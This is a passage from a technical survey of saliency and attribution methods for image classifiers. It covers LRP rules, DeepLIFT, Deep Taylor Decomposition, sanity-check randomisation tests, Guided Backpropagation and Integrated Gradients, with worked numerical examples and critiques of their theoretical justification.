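h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) = 1

f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 6 and −1 to the output, so these are their relevances. The pixels contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, so they receive 2 and 4 of its relevance of 6. They contribute 3 and −2 to h₂, whose total input is 1, so they receive −3 and 2 of its relevance of −1. Adding each pixel's shares gives scores of −1 and 6, which sum to the correct total of 5.

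Both hidden units are on, so near this image the network computes 2(x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂. Its gradient is (−1, 3), and gradient × input gives (−1, 6) as well. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for every network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proof goes down the layers and shows that in each of them

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ

At the output this is true because the relevance is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for the units j of some layer. Inserting it into the LRP-0 rule gives, for a unit i in the layer below,

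Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. These are also the slopes of a ReLU, so by the chain rule the last sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ. The equation therefore holds one layer down as well. In the bottom layer, aᵢ is the pixel value xᵢ, and the equation becomes gradient × input.

With biases, LRP-0 still equals gradient × input but no longer conserves the total relevance. The denominator zⱼ includes the bias, so the messages out of a unit add up to Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the rest goes to the bias. Bach and colleagues also allow the bias's share to be redistributed over the inputs, which restores conservation but loses the equality. For the single unit max(0, x + 1) at x = 1, whose output is 2, the pixel gets 1 without redistribution and 2 with it. LRP-0 both conserves the total and equals gradient × input only in a network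 without biases. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) extends the equality to networks with max-pooling, where a unit outputs its largest input and passes all its relevance back to that input.

For a ReLU network, the first LRP rule proposed by Bach and colleagues is gradient × input, so it has the same weaknesses, such as a score of 0 for every pixel whose value is 0. This weakens part of their original case for LRP. They argued that derivatives at the image itself are not useful for dividing up a prediction, and they presented LRP as a more general principle that doesn't need them.

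Which pixels have the value 0 depends on how the image is encoded. In tests on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues set blank paper to −1 and ink to 1 so that blank pixels could also get nonzero scores. In the resulting maps, the gap at the top of a 4 counted as evidence for "4" and against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. If blank paper had been 0, LRP-0 would have given the gap a score of 0.

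With other activation functions, LRP-0 and gradient × input differ because aⱼ/zⱼ is no longer the slope at zⱼ. For tanh, which is zero at zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and zⱼ, which is a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid function outputs ½ at zero, so the ratio becomes very large when zⱼ is near zero, reaching about 50 at zⱼ = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, even when they added a small stabilising constant to the denominator.

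### The epsilon, alpha-beta and z-plus rules

That constant comes from the epsilon rule. Bach and colleagues were concerned that the contributions to a unit may almost cancel, so that zⱼ is close to zero and the messages become very large. They therefore move the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount ε:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, the messages can't explode, because the equation just proved shows that Rⱼ shrinks with zⱼ and their ratio stays equal to the slope. In practice, LRP-ε is more useful for smoothing, since it damps units whose inputs nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues compared two settings on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and the maps had finer detail and more negative scores with ε = 0.01 than with ε = 100. However, some relevance is lost at every layer, and a very large ε absorbs all of it.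 When ε is small, the result stays close to gradient × input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used ε = 0.1, which it calls relatively large, and still reports scores that resembled those of gradient × input.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to unit j and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones. Then

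Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1, so a unit passes twice its relevance to the inputs that raised its activation and −1 times its relevance to those that lowered it. Many later papers put a minus sign in front of β and write the same setting as α = 2, β = 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends these values because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which has no bearing on whether the heatmaps describe the classifier correctly.

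Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) points out that several other methods use this rule, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, and that the maps lose information about the upper layers as networks get deeper. In the two-pixel network, only h₁ contributes positively to the output unit, so h₁ gets the whole relevance of 5. The rule splits this between the pixels in the ratio 1 to 2, giving scores of about (1.67, 3.33).

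The same network shows that the alpha-beta rule can fail to conserve relevance. With α = 2 and β = −1, the hidden units get relevances of 10 and −5. Both contributions to h₁ are positive, so there is no negative contribution to receive the offsetting −10, and h₁ passes on 20 instead of 10. The pixel scores are (−3.33, 18.33), which total 15 for a class score of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri describe this failure, which occurs at any unit whose contributions all have the same sign, and note that the literature leaves the necessary assumption implicit. Their earlier paper, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), stated that α + β = 1 guarantees conservation. They propose dividing the relevance of such a unit in proportion to its contributions.

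| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), original | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), with the remedy | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

LRP-0 and z-plus both conserve the total, but they disagree on whether the first pixel counts for or against the class. Tests on altered images also disagree. Making the first pixel slightly brighter lowers the class score, which agrees with LRP-0. Making it black also lowers the score, from 5 to 4, because h₂ switches off. This result agrees with z-plus. But if the second pixel is black, switching on the first lowers the score from 0 to −1, so by this test the first pixel counts against the class. The sign depends on which change is made to the image, and conservation does not specify one. The z-plus map's agreement with one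 test is not evidence in its favor, because the rule never gives a pixel a negative score when the class score is positive.

### What singles out a rule

Bach and colleagues left open whether there is an analytical justification for making messages proportional to contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri offer a partial answer. Their theorem starts from a reference value for each connection, taken from the network's forward computation. Exactly one way of distributing relevance satisfies conservation and divides every unit's relevance in proportion to these values. Formally, it is the only conserving distribution with zero relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If the reference values are the contributions zᵢⱼ, the result is LRP-0. Using the positive parts zᵢⱼ⁺ gives the z-plus rule, and using a weighted combination of positive and negative parts gives the alpha-beta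 rule.

Under the theorem, each rule is the unique solution of a different well-defined problem. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither determines which reference to prefer nor guarantees faithfulness. The scores also depend on whether relevance is compared with the reference unit by unit or connection by connection. With the same reference values, comparing by connection generally leads to a different distribution, which they call Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. In their experiments on VGG-16, the rules conserved the class score up to rounding error, but the maps differed in sign, in how much relevance went to the biases and in how well they picked out the object.

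In practice, the user has to choose the rule and its parameters. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes using either the epsilon rule or the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions, in the higher layers of a network. It criticises the need to adjust the parameters or mix the rules depending on the dataset. With the alpha-beta rule, if α + β is not 1, the messages out of every unit add up to a constant multiple of its relevance, and the factor compounds from layer to layer, as *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes. A heatmap labelled only "LRP" could have come from any of these settings, and the two-pixel network shows that different settings can produce scores that differ in sign.

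### DeepLIFT: differences from a baseline

None of the LRP rules compares the image with a baseline explicitly. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, does. It runs the network on both the image and a baseline x′, and records every contribution in both runs. The relevance of the output unit is the difference f(x) − f(x′), and each unit divides its relevance in proportion to how much the contributions changed:

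Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − z′ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

This is DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule. (A variant called RevealCancel works differently.) Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and absorb nothing.

Comparing the image with a baseline solves the saturation problem of the unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), for which gradient × input gave a blank map at (1, 0.5). The unit's input falls by 1.5 between the black baseline and the image, with the first pixel contributing 1 and the second 0.5. DeepLIFT divides the change in output, −1, in the same ratio and gives the pixels scores of −0.67 and −0.33.

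In the network with two hidden units, a black baseline makes every hidden unit zero, and DeepLIFT gives the same scores as LRP-0, (−1, 6). Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero. A different baseline can change the scores. For x′ = (0, 1), the hidden units are 1 and 0 and the class score is 2, which leaves a difference of 3 to explain, with h₁ accounting for 4 and h₂ for −1. Both pixels are brighter by 1 than in the baseline, so each receives 2 from h₁. The input of h₂ rises from −1 to 1, with changes of 3 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, so DeepLIFT splits its −1 into −1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The total scores are (0.5, 2.5), and the first pixel now counts in favour of the class.

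Multiplying the gradient by the same pixel differences would give (−1, 3), which sums to only 2. The gradient does not reflect that h₂ is off at the baseline. DeepLIFT accounts for this by replacing each unit's slope with its average slope between baseline and image, which is ½ for h₂.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. This is because the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along the straight path from baseline to image. In deeper networks the rate varies, and the two methods can give different scores. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two sets of scores on image classifiers, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients.

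DeepLIFT's scores may not add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline when a network multiplies the outputs of units with each other, as some recurrent networks do. One example is the function max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂). At (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

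## Whether propagation rules stay valid in deep networks

The argument for propagation rules starts from the premises that every layer of a ReLU network is almost linear and that linear functions are easy to explain. Each layer computes weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. In a linear function, each input contributes its weight times its value. Bach and colleagues, among others, concluded that a chain of such explanations, one per layer, explains the whole network.

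Both premises are true, but the conclusion needs a further assumption. Below the output layer, a rule divides a unit's relevance rather than its output, and that relevance also depends on other units in the same layer. Dividing the relevance in the same proportions as the output makes sense if the relevance is the output times a constant. LRP-0 meets this condition within a linear region, where that constant is a fixed slope, and applying the rule through every layer then gives gradient × input.

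Under the z-plus rule, which passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions, a hidden unit's relevance is not always a constant times its activation. For example, if f = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃) and all three hidden units are at 1, the output is 1 and h₁ gets half of it. Doubling h₁ raises the output to 2 and the share of h₁ to two thirds, so its relevance rises from 0.5 to 1.33. If its relevance were a constant times h₁, it would rise only to 1.

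### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive propagation rules from a mathematical principle. They start from the Taylor approximation that Bach and colleagues had considered for whole classifiers, which compares the image with a nearby *root point* x̃ where the class score is zero. Finding the nearest root point of a deep network is slow and may fail, and much of the class score can get lost in the approximation error. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore applies the approximation to one unit at a time. It treats the relevance Rⱼ of a unit as a function of the activations aᵢ in the layer below, chooses a root point ã⁽ʲ⁾ at which this function is zero, and adds up the results for all units j:

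Rᵢ = Σⱼ (slope of Rⱼ in aᵢ at ã⁽ʲ⁾) · (aᵢ − ãᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the map.

A single unit has many root points, and each leads to a different rule. The unit max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 2) and reaches zero wherever x₂ = 3x₁. The table shows how the rules from three of these points divide a relevance of 1 between x₁ and x₂.

| Rule | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
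| w² (nearest root point) | (0.7, 2.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Z-plus (change only inputs with positive weights) | (0.67, 2) | (1, 0) |
| LRP-0 (origin) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |

Montavon and colleagues use the w² rule for inputs that can take any value, the z-plus rule for inputs that can't be negative, such as ReLU outputs, and a third rule for pixels with a fixed minimum and maximum. For networks with one layer of ReLU units, a summed output and no positive biases, they prove that these rules conserve the output and never produce negative scores. These properties don't guarantee a correct map. As they point out, a map that gives every pixel an equal share of the output has both. Ruling out negative scores also amounts to assuming that no pixel counts against the class.

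For deeper networks, they write a unit's relevance as its activation pattern times two factors that depend only weakly on the activations and that they "approximated as constant terms". This assumption fails for max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃). Their alternative trains a small extra network to predict the relevances, and it conserves the total only up to the prediction error. They used the training-free version on large image classifiers such as GoogLeNet. The theory that people cite for deep networks therefore combines a proof for one layer with an approximation for the rest.

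### Where the root points have to lie

The derivation has nevertheless contributed to LRP's reputation. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote an overview from the same year that praises LRP for a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". They analysed the recursion itself, so their results cover every rule derived from it.

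Sixt and Landgraf's first result limits the choice of root points. In a ReLU network, the Taylor formula is exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, because the slopes are the same there. Outside the region, the slopes can be completely different, and the error has no bound. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer can't enlarge the set of admissible root points, although Montavon and colleagues had hoped it would make them easier to find. At each layer, the root point must stay within the linear region of the network from that layer to the output. These regions may be tiny, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

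Even the origin may be inadmissible, because it can lie in a different linear region from the input. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root point. The unit max(0, x − 1) meets this requirement, but its slope is 0 at the origin and 1 at an input of x = 2.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that if all root points are admissible and stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the pixel scores equal the gradient times x − x̃, apart from a constant term. This is gradient × input with the root point as the baseline. Choosing one fixed root point per linear region would be natural, but the recursion would then give no improvement over the gradient, which Montavon and colleagues wanted to replace with something more stable.

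If the root points move with the activations, almost any map is possible. For example, suppose a one-pixel network computes f = 2h with h = max(0, x), the input is x = 1, and the root point is 0.5 at both steps. The relevance of h is 2(h − h̃) = 1, where h̃ is the root point for h. The next step multiplies the slope of this relevance by x − 0.5. If h̃ is fixed, the slope is 2 and the pixel scores 1. If instead h̃ = 0.5 + k(h − 1), then at h = 1 the root point is still 0.5 and the relevance is still 1, but the slope is 2(1 − k). The pixel then scores −1 with k = 2 and 10 with k = −9. Sixt and Landgraf's general formulation allows such root points, although they do not bring the relevance to zero. Requiring that they do would determine the total, but not how to divide it among several inputs, as the three root points in the table show.

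Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the usual rules put their root points. They ran 1,000 random inputs through an untrained network with three layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases. For each rule, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root point. Every rule placed some root points where the gradient was different, and so outside the region. Some root points even had the same output as the original input, so they could not explain that output. A single counterexample disproves a general guarantee, even if it comes from a small, untrained network. But results from such a network can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in real classifiers.

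These results remove the theoretical justification for the rules, but a rule without a valid derivation could still produce good maps. The choice of rule has also been partly a matter of taste. A 2019 overview by Montavon and others, which Sixt and Landgraf quote, advises practitioners to ask the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

### Why the class drops out of the map

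Sixt and colleagues had already found a more concrete problem with the z-plus rule in 2020. Under this rule, going down one layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The whole map is therefore

Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · r

where r contains the class score in the position of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere.

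Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices tends to a rank-one matrix if the matrices stay bounded in size and converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix has the form c · γᵀ, so its product with r is the fixed vector c times the number γᵀr. The choice of class affects only this number. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the number except possibly its sign.

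The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of the first matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces new columns that are mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each further matrix until all the columns point in almost the same direction.

For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in the layer below. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second.

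| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers, the maps for the two classes are almost identical, even though each step conserved the total and divided it reasonably. Gibaru and Nyiri's uniqueness theorem shows that the z-plus rule is the only solution to a well-defined problem at each step, but it does not prevent the maps from becoming this similar.

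The shares depend on the activations, so maps of different images still differ, and a map may outline an object quite well. But the map is no longer connected to the class it is supposed to explain.

The theorem applies only to infinitely long products, so Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within floating-point precision. Convolutional layers can slow this convergence because their units pass relevance only to nearby locations, so two distant units have no inputs in common and their columns are at right angles. If each unit takes input from only one location, convergence happens separately at each location, and the upper layers can still determine which parts of the image get more relevance.

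### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained networks, using a six-layer network for small images and two ImageNet classifiers from the mid-2010s, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They ran a range of methods on 200 validation images.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were practically indistinguishable.

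Sixt and colleagues also measured the convergence directly by replacing the relevances in the last layer with two lists of random numbers and propagating both downward. If the product of the matrices has rank one, the two results are parallel. For most of the modified rules, the typical cosine similarity across 1,000 runs reached at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly parallel. With the z-plus rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so the problem is not confined to very deep networks.

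The theorem doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1, whose matrices have negative entries, but this rule also converged. A more extreme setting, α = 5 and β = −4, converged less on VGG-16 and gave noisier maps. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. Sixt and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT didn't because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

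A common remedy is to use LRP-0 in the last, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 this made the maps respond to changes in the upper layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas while the fine detail stayed the same. It did not solve the problem for ResNet-50, which averages over the whole image just before its only fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem for years partly because images in standard datasets usually contain a single class of object, so a map that always outlines the object looks right.

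In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek reported results that seemed to contradict this. Their network answered questions about computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects were known, and z-plus maps highlighted those objects well. They suggested that the convergence might matter only for networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf retrained the same kind of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and computed 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the maps a lot, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question barely changed them.

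This happens because the network combines an encoding of the question with the features of each pair of image locations. The question therefore changes the activations, which determine the shares, so the maps can highlight the right object without reflecting the answer. If the maps for "cube" and "sphere" look the same, they can't show which answer the object supports. Similar locations are arguably to be expected, though, because the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" are in the same object.

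### The parameter randomisation test

Sixt and colleagues built their tests on an earlier one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network after replacing learned weights with random ones. The *cascading* version randomises the top layer first and continues downward until no learned weights remain. The *independent* version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others intact. If the map hardly changes although the network now computes something else, the method can't help debug the network.

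They applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and to smaller networks trained on digits and clothing images. The maps of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did not, however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. Their own tests still confirmed the main finding, because Guided Backpropagation's maps on VGG-16 stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. LRP with the z-plus rule also failed the test, and its maps remained very similar even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

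For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With absolute scores, the maps before and after randomisation were still similar, and a bird remained recognisable after several blocks had lost their learned weights. With signed scores, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which randomisation does not affect, so the bird's shape in the maps comes partly from the photograph itself. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, was strikingly similar to some of the maps.

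Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that copied the network's weights into the pixels in arbitrary order would pass, but its maps would explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues recommend running the test before using a method in practice.

### Why Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer but sets its negative values to zero at every ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed the method theoretically in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues summarise their result as showing that, under certain conditions, the method partially reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights.

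Suppose, for example, that a hidden layer has three units with weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that the image is (1, 0). All three units are on, because each weight vector has a positive dot product with the image. Suppose also that one class's score is the sum of the first two units' outputs minus the third, and that a rival class's score uses the opposite signs.

| Class | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
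|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| −h₁ − h₂ + h₃ | (−1, −2) | (1, −1) |

The gradients of the two classes are exact opposites. Guided Backpropagation drops the units with negative weights and adds up the remaining weight vectors. These vectors all have a positive dot product with the image, so their sum does too, whichever class is chosen. With many random units, the components perpendicular to the image cancel and both sums approach the image itself.

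*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends this account to the z-plus rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All these modified backpropagation (BP) methods discard negative terms as they work back from the output to the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting map is approximately proportional to the image for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, whose random weights favour no direction. Nie and colleagues' proof had required normally distributed weights. A further theorem, which helps to extend the argument to several layers, requires the weight vectors of a layer to be equally long and at right angles to one another.

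Trained networks meet these conditions only roughly. Zheng and colleagues measured the weights of a trained VGG-16 and found that they deviate from the conditions more than a random network's weights do, and that the maps resemble the image less. For a photograph of a bird, the trained network's maps kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches in the background. So training affects what the maps show, even though the proof applies only to random weights.

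Zheng and colleagues also argue against the rank-one explanation. They set most of the weights in a trained VGG-16 to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in one fully connected layer, and the maps changed much more than when they randomised the weights. They infer that the methods are not inherently insensitive to the upper layers. But removing so many weights can produce columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and the rank-one theorem excludes both. The experiment is better evidence that randomising weights is an unusually mild kind of damage for these methods. The theorem still doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which does not work by multiplying non-negative matrices, so the alignment account explains more of the methods.

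According to Zheng and colleagues, such maps show which information from the image the network uses and do not score the pixels. If this is right, the maps may be useful, but they are not pixel attributions.

### Flaws in the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. (Binder and four of the five co-authors had helped to develop LRP.) The team found that it disagreed with deletion tests, which cover the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better at deletion than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but worse at randomisation.

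Their first explanation is that the test favors noisy maps. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so two unrelated random maps score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a method can do well merely because it is noisy.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers changes the network less than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whether the upper layers' weights are learned or random. A faithful map must therefore give this pixel a score of zero in both cases. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential after randomisation. For a unit with random weights and two equally numerous groups of inputs, one with activations at least ten times as large as the other's, they calculate that the small activations outweigh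 a positive contribution from the large ones with a probability of at most about 3%.

Networks such as ResNet have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. A small change in the map was appropriate because most of the signal had bypassed the randomised layer.

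Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of large activations. They propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% that were not zero. When they started from the upper layers, the two maps were the same. This counts against large activations as the main cause, but the rank-one theorem also predicts this result for the z-plus rule, since the starting point hardly matters after enough layers.

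Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on the maps. This is a fair limit on the test, but there is other evidence against the z-plus rule. Its maps on VGG-16 also stayed nearly the same when they were computed for a different class, and the objections to randomisation don't apply to that result because changing the class alters no weights.

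Attempts to repair the test have had limited success. Binder and colleagues suggest counting only pixels to which the network responds and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but they admit that such corrections are hard to define formally or have to be worked out for each architecture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the original test depends on the data. It instead uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good method should highlight a different object for each network, and neither map should look like that of a random network. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the modified test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. However, it checks only whether a map finds the object that matters,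 not whether it distinguishes between the classes that the object could belong to.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and repeatedly combine information across them. The case for propagation rules is weaker for these models because their layers are not piecewise linear. In their proofs for ReLU networks, Sixt and Landgraf can drop all terms beyond the first derivatives, but they note that these terms do not vanish for transformers. For smooth activation functions in general, each step of the recursion adds another order of derivatives, so a twelve-layer network would involve twelfth-order derivatives, and nobody knows how such chains behave. Researchers have adapted LRP to transformers, but Deep Taylor Decomposition as it stands does not justify the adapted rules.

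The randomisation test is still used on these models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable at the patch level, and randomises its blocks step by step. The maps from before and after randomisation had little in common, from which the paper infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that HiT's maps depend on its learned weights, which is also true of many maps that misrepresent the model.

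## Completeness: scores that add up to the output

Completeness requires the pixel scores to add up to the difference between the class scores of the input and the baseline, Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′). Unlike conservation, it doesn't restrict the intermediate steps, so it also applies to methods that don't assign scores layer by layer. When LRP conserves relevance, its pixel scores add up to f(x), so it is complete only if the baseline's class score is zero. DeepLIFT distributes f(x) − f(x′) instead, so it is complete whenever it conserves that total.

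Even a complete layer-by-layer method can give scores that depend on how a network is built. With relu(z) = max(0, z), the networks relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂)) and relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂)) have the same output for every image. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and with a baseline of zeros DeepLIFT divides it into (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect and require *implementation invariance*, which means that networks computing the same function must get the same map. A method can ensure this by using only the function's outputs and gradients.

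### Integrated Gradients

The single-pixel network f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x) shows how averaging gradients leads to completeness. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives the pixel a score of 0, although the pixel raised the output by 1. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

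Integrated Gradients does the same for any number of pixels. It follows the straight path γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) from the baseline at t = 0 to the image at t = 1. Let h(t) = f(γ(t)) be the class score along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

h′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives the total change h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The integral of the sum is also a sum of integrals, one per pixel, and these are the scores:

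φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) dt

The scores must therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′). Both versions of the two-pixel network above switch on halfway along the path and then have the gradient (1, −1), so Integrated Gradients gives both versions the scores (1.5, −0.5).

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, and the proof of completeness has to allow for them. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that these assumptions are not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is flat almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions of bounded steepness, which include ReLU networks, provided that the gradient exists at almost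 every point of the path itself.

This last condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a black baseline, because the path runs entirely along the kink x₁ = x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the scores are then undefined. Software still returns scores. If it sets the slope of relu to 0 at the kink, it gives (0, 1) when the code computes the maximum as relu(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) when the code swaps the pixels, and both maps are complete.

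Software also replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. For the one-pixel network, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which describes a variant with causal paths, uses the term "completeness delta" for the gap between the computed total and the true difference. Measuring this gap doesn't require the correct map, so it is a convenient check on the arithmetic.

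Some variants of integrated gradients weight certain parts of the path more heavily than others. According to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), their scores are complete only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. This condition is necessary for a method that has to be complete for every model, but a particular model may not require it. For a linear model, any weights that average 1 preserve completeness.

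### Choosing the baseline

Completeness holds for any baseline, so it does not help in choosing one. Like gradient × input, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that matches the baseline. For example, the output of f(x) = 1 − x is highest when the pixel is black (x = 0), and that pixel's score is 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white one.

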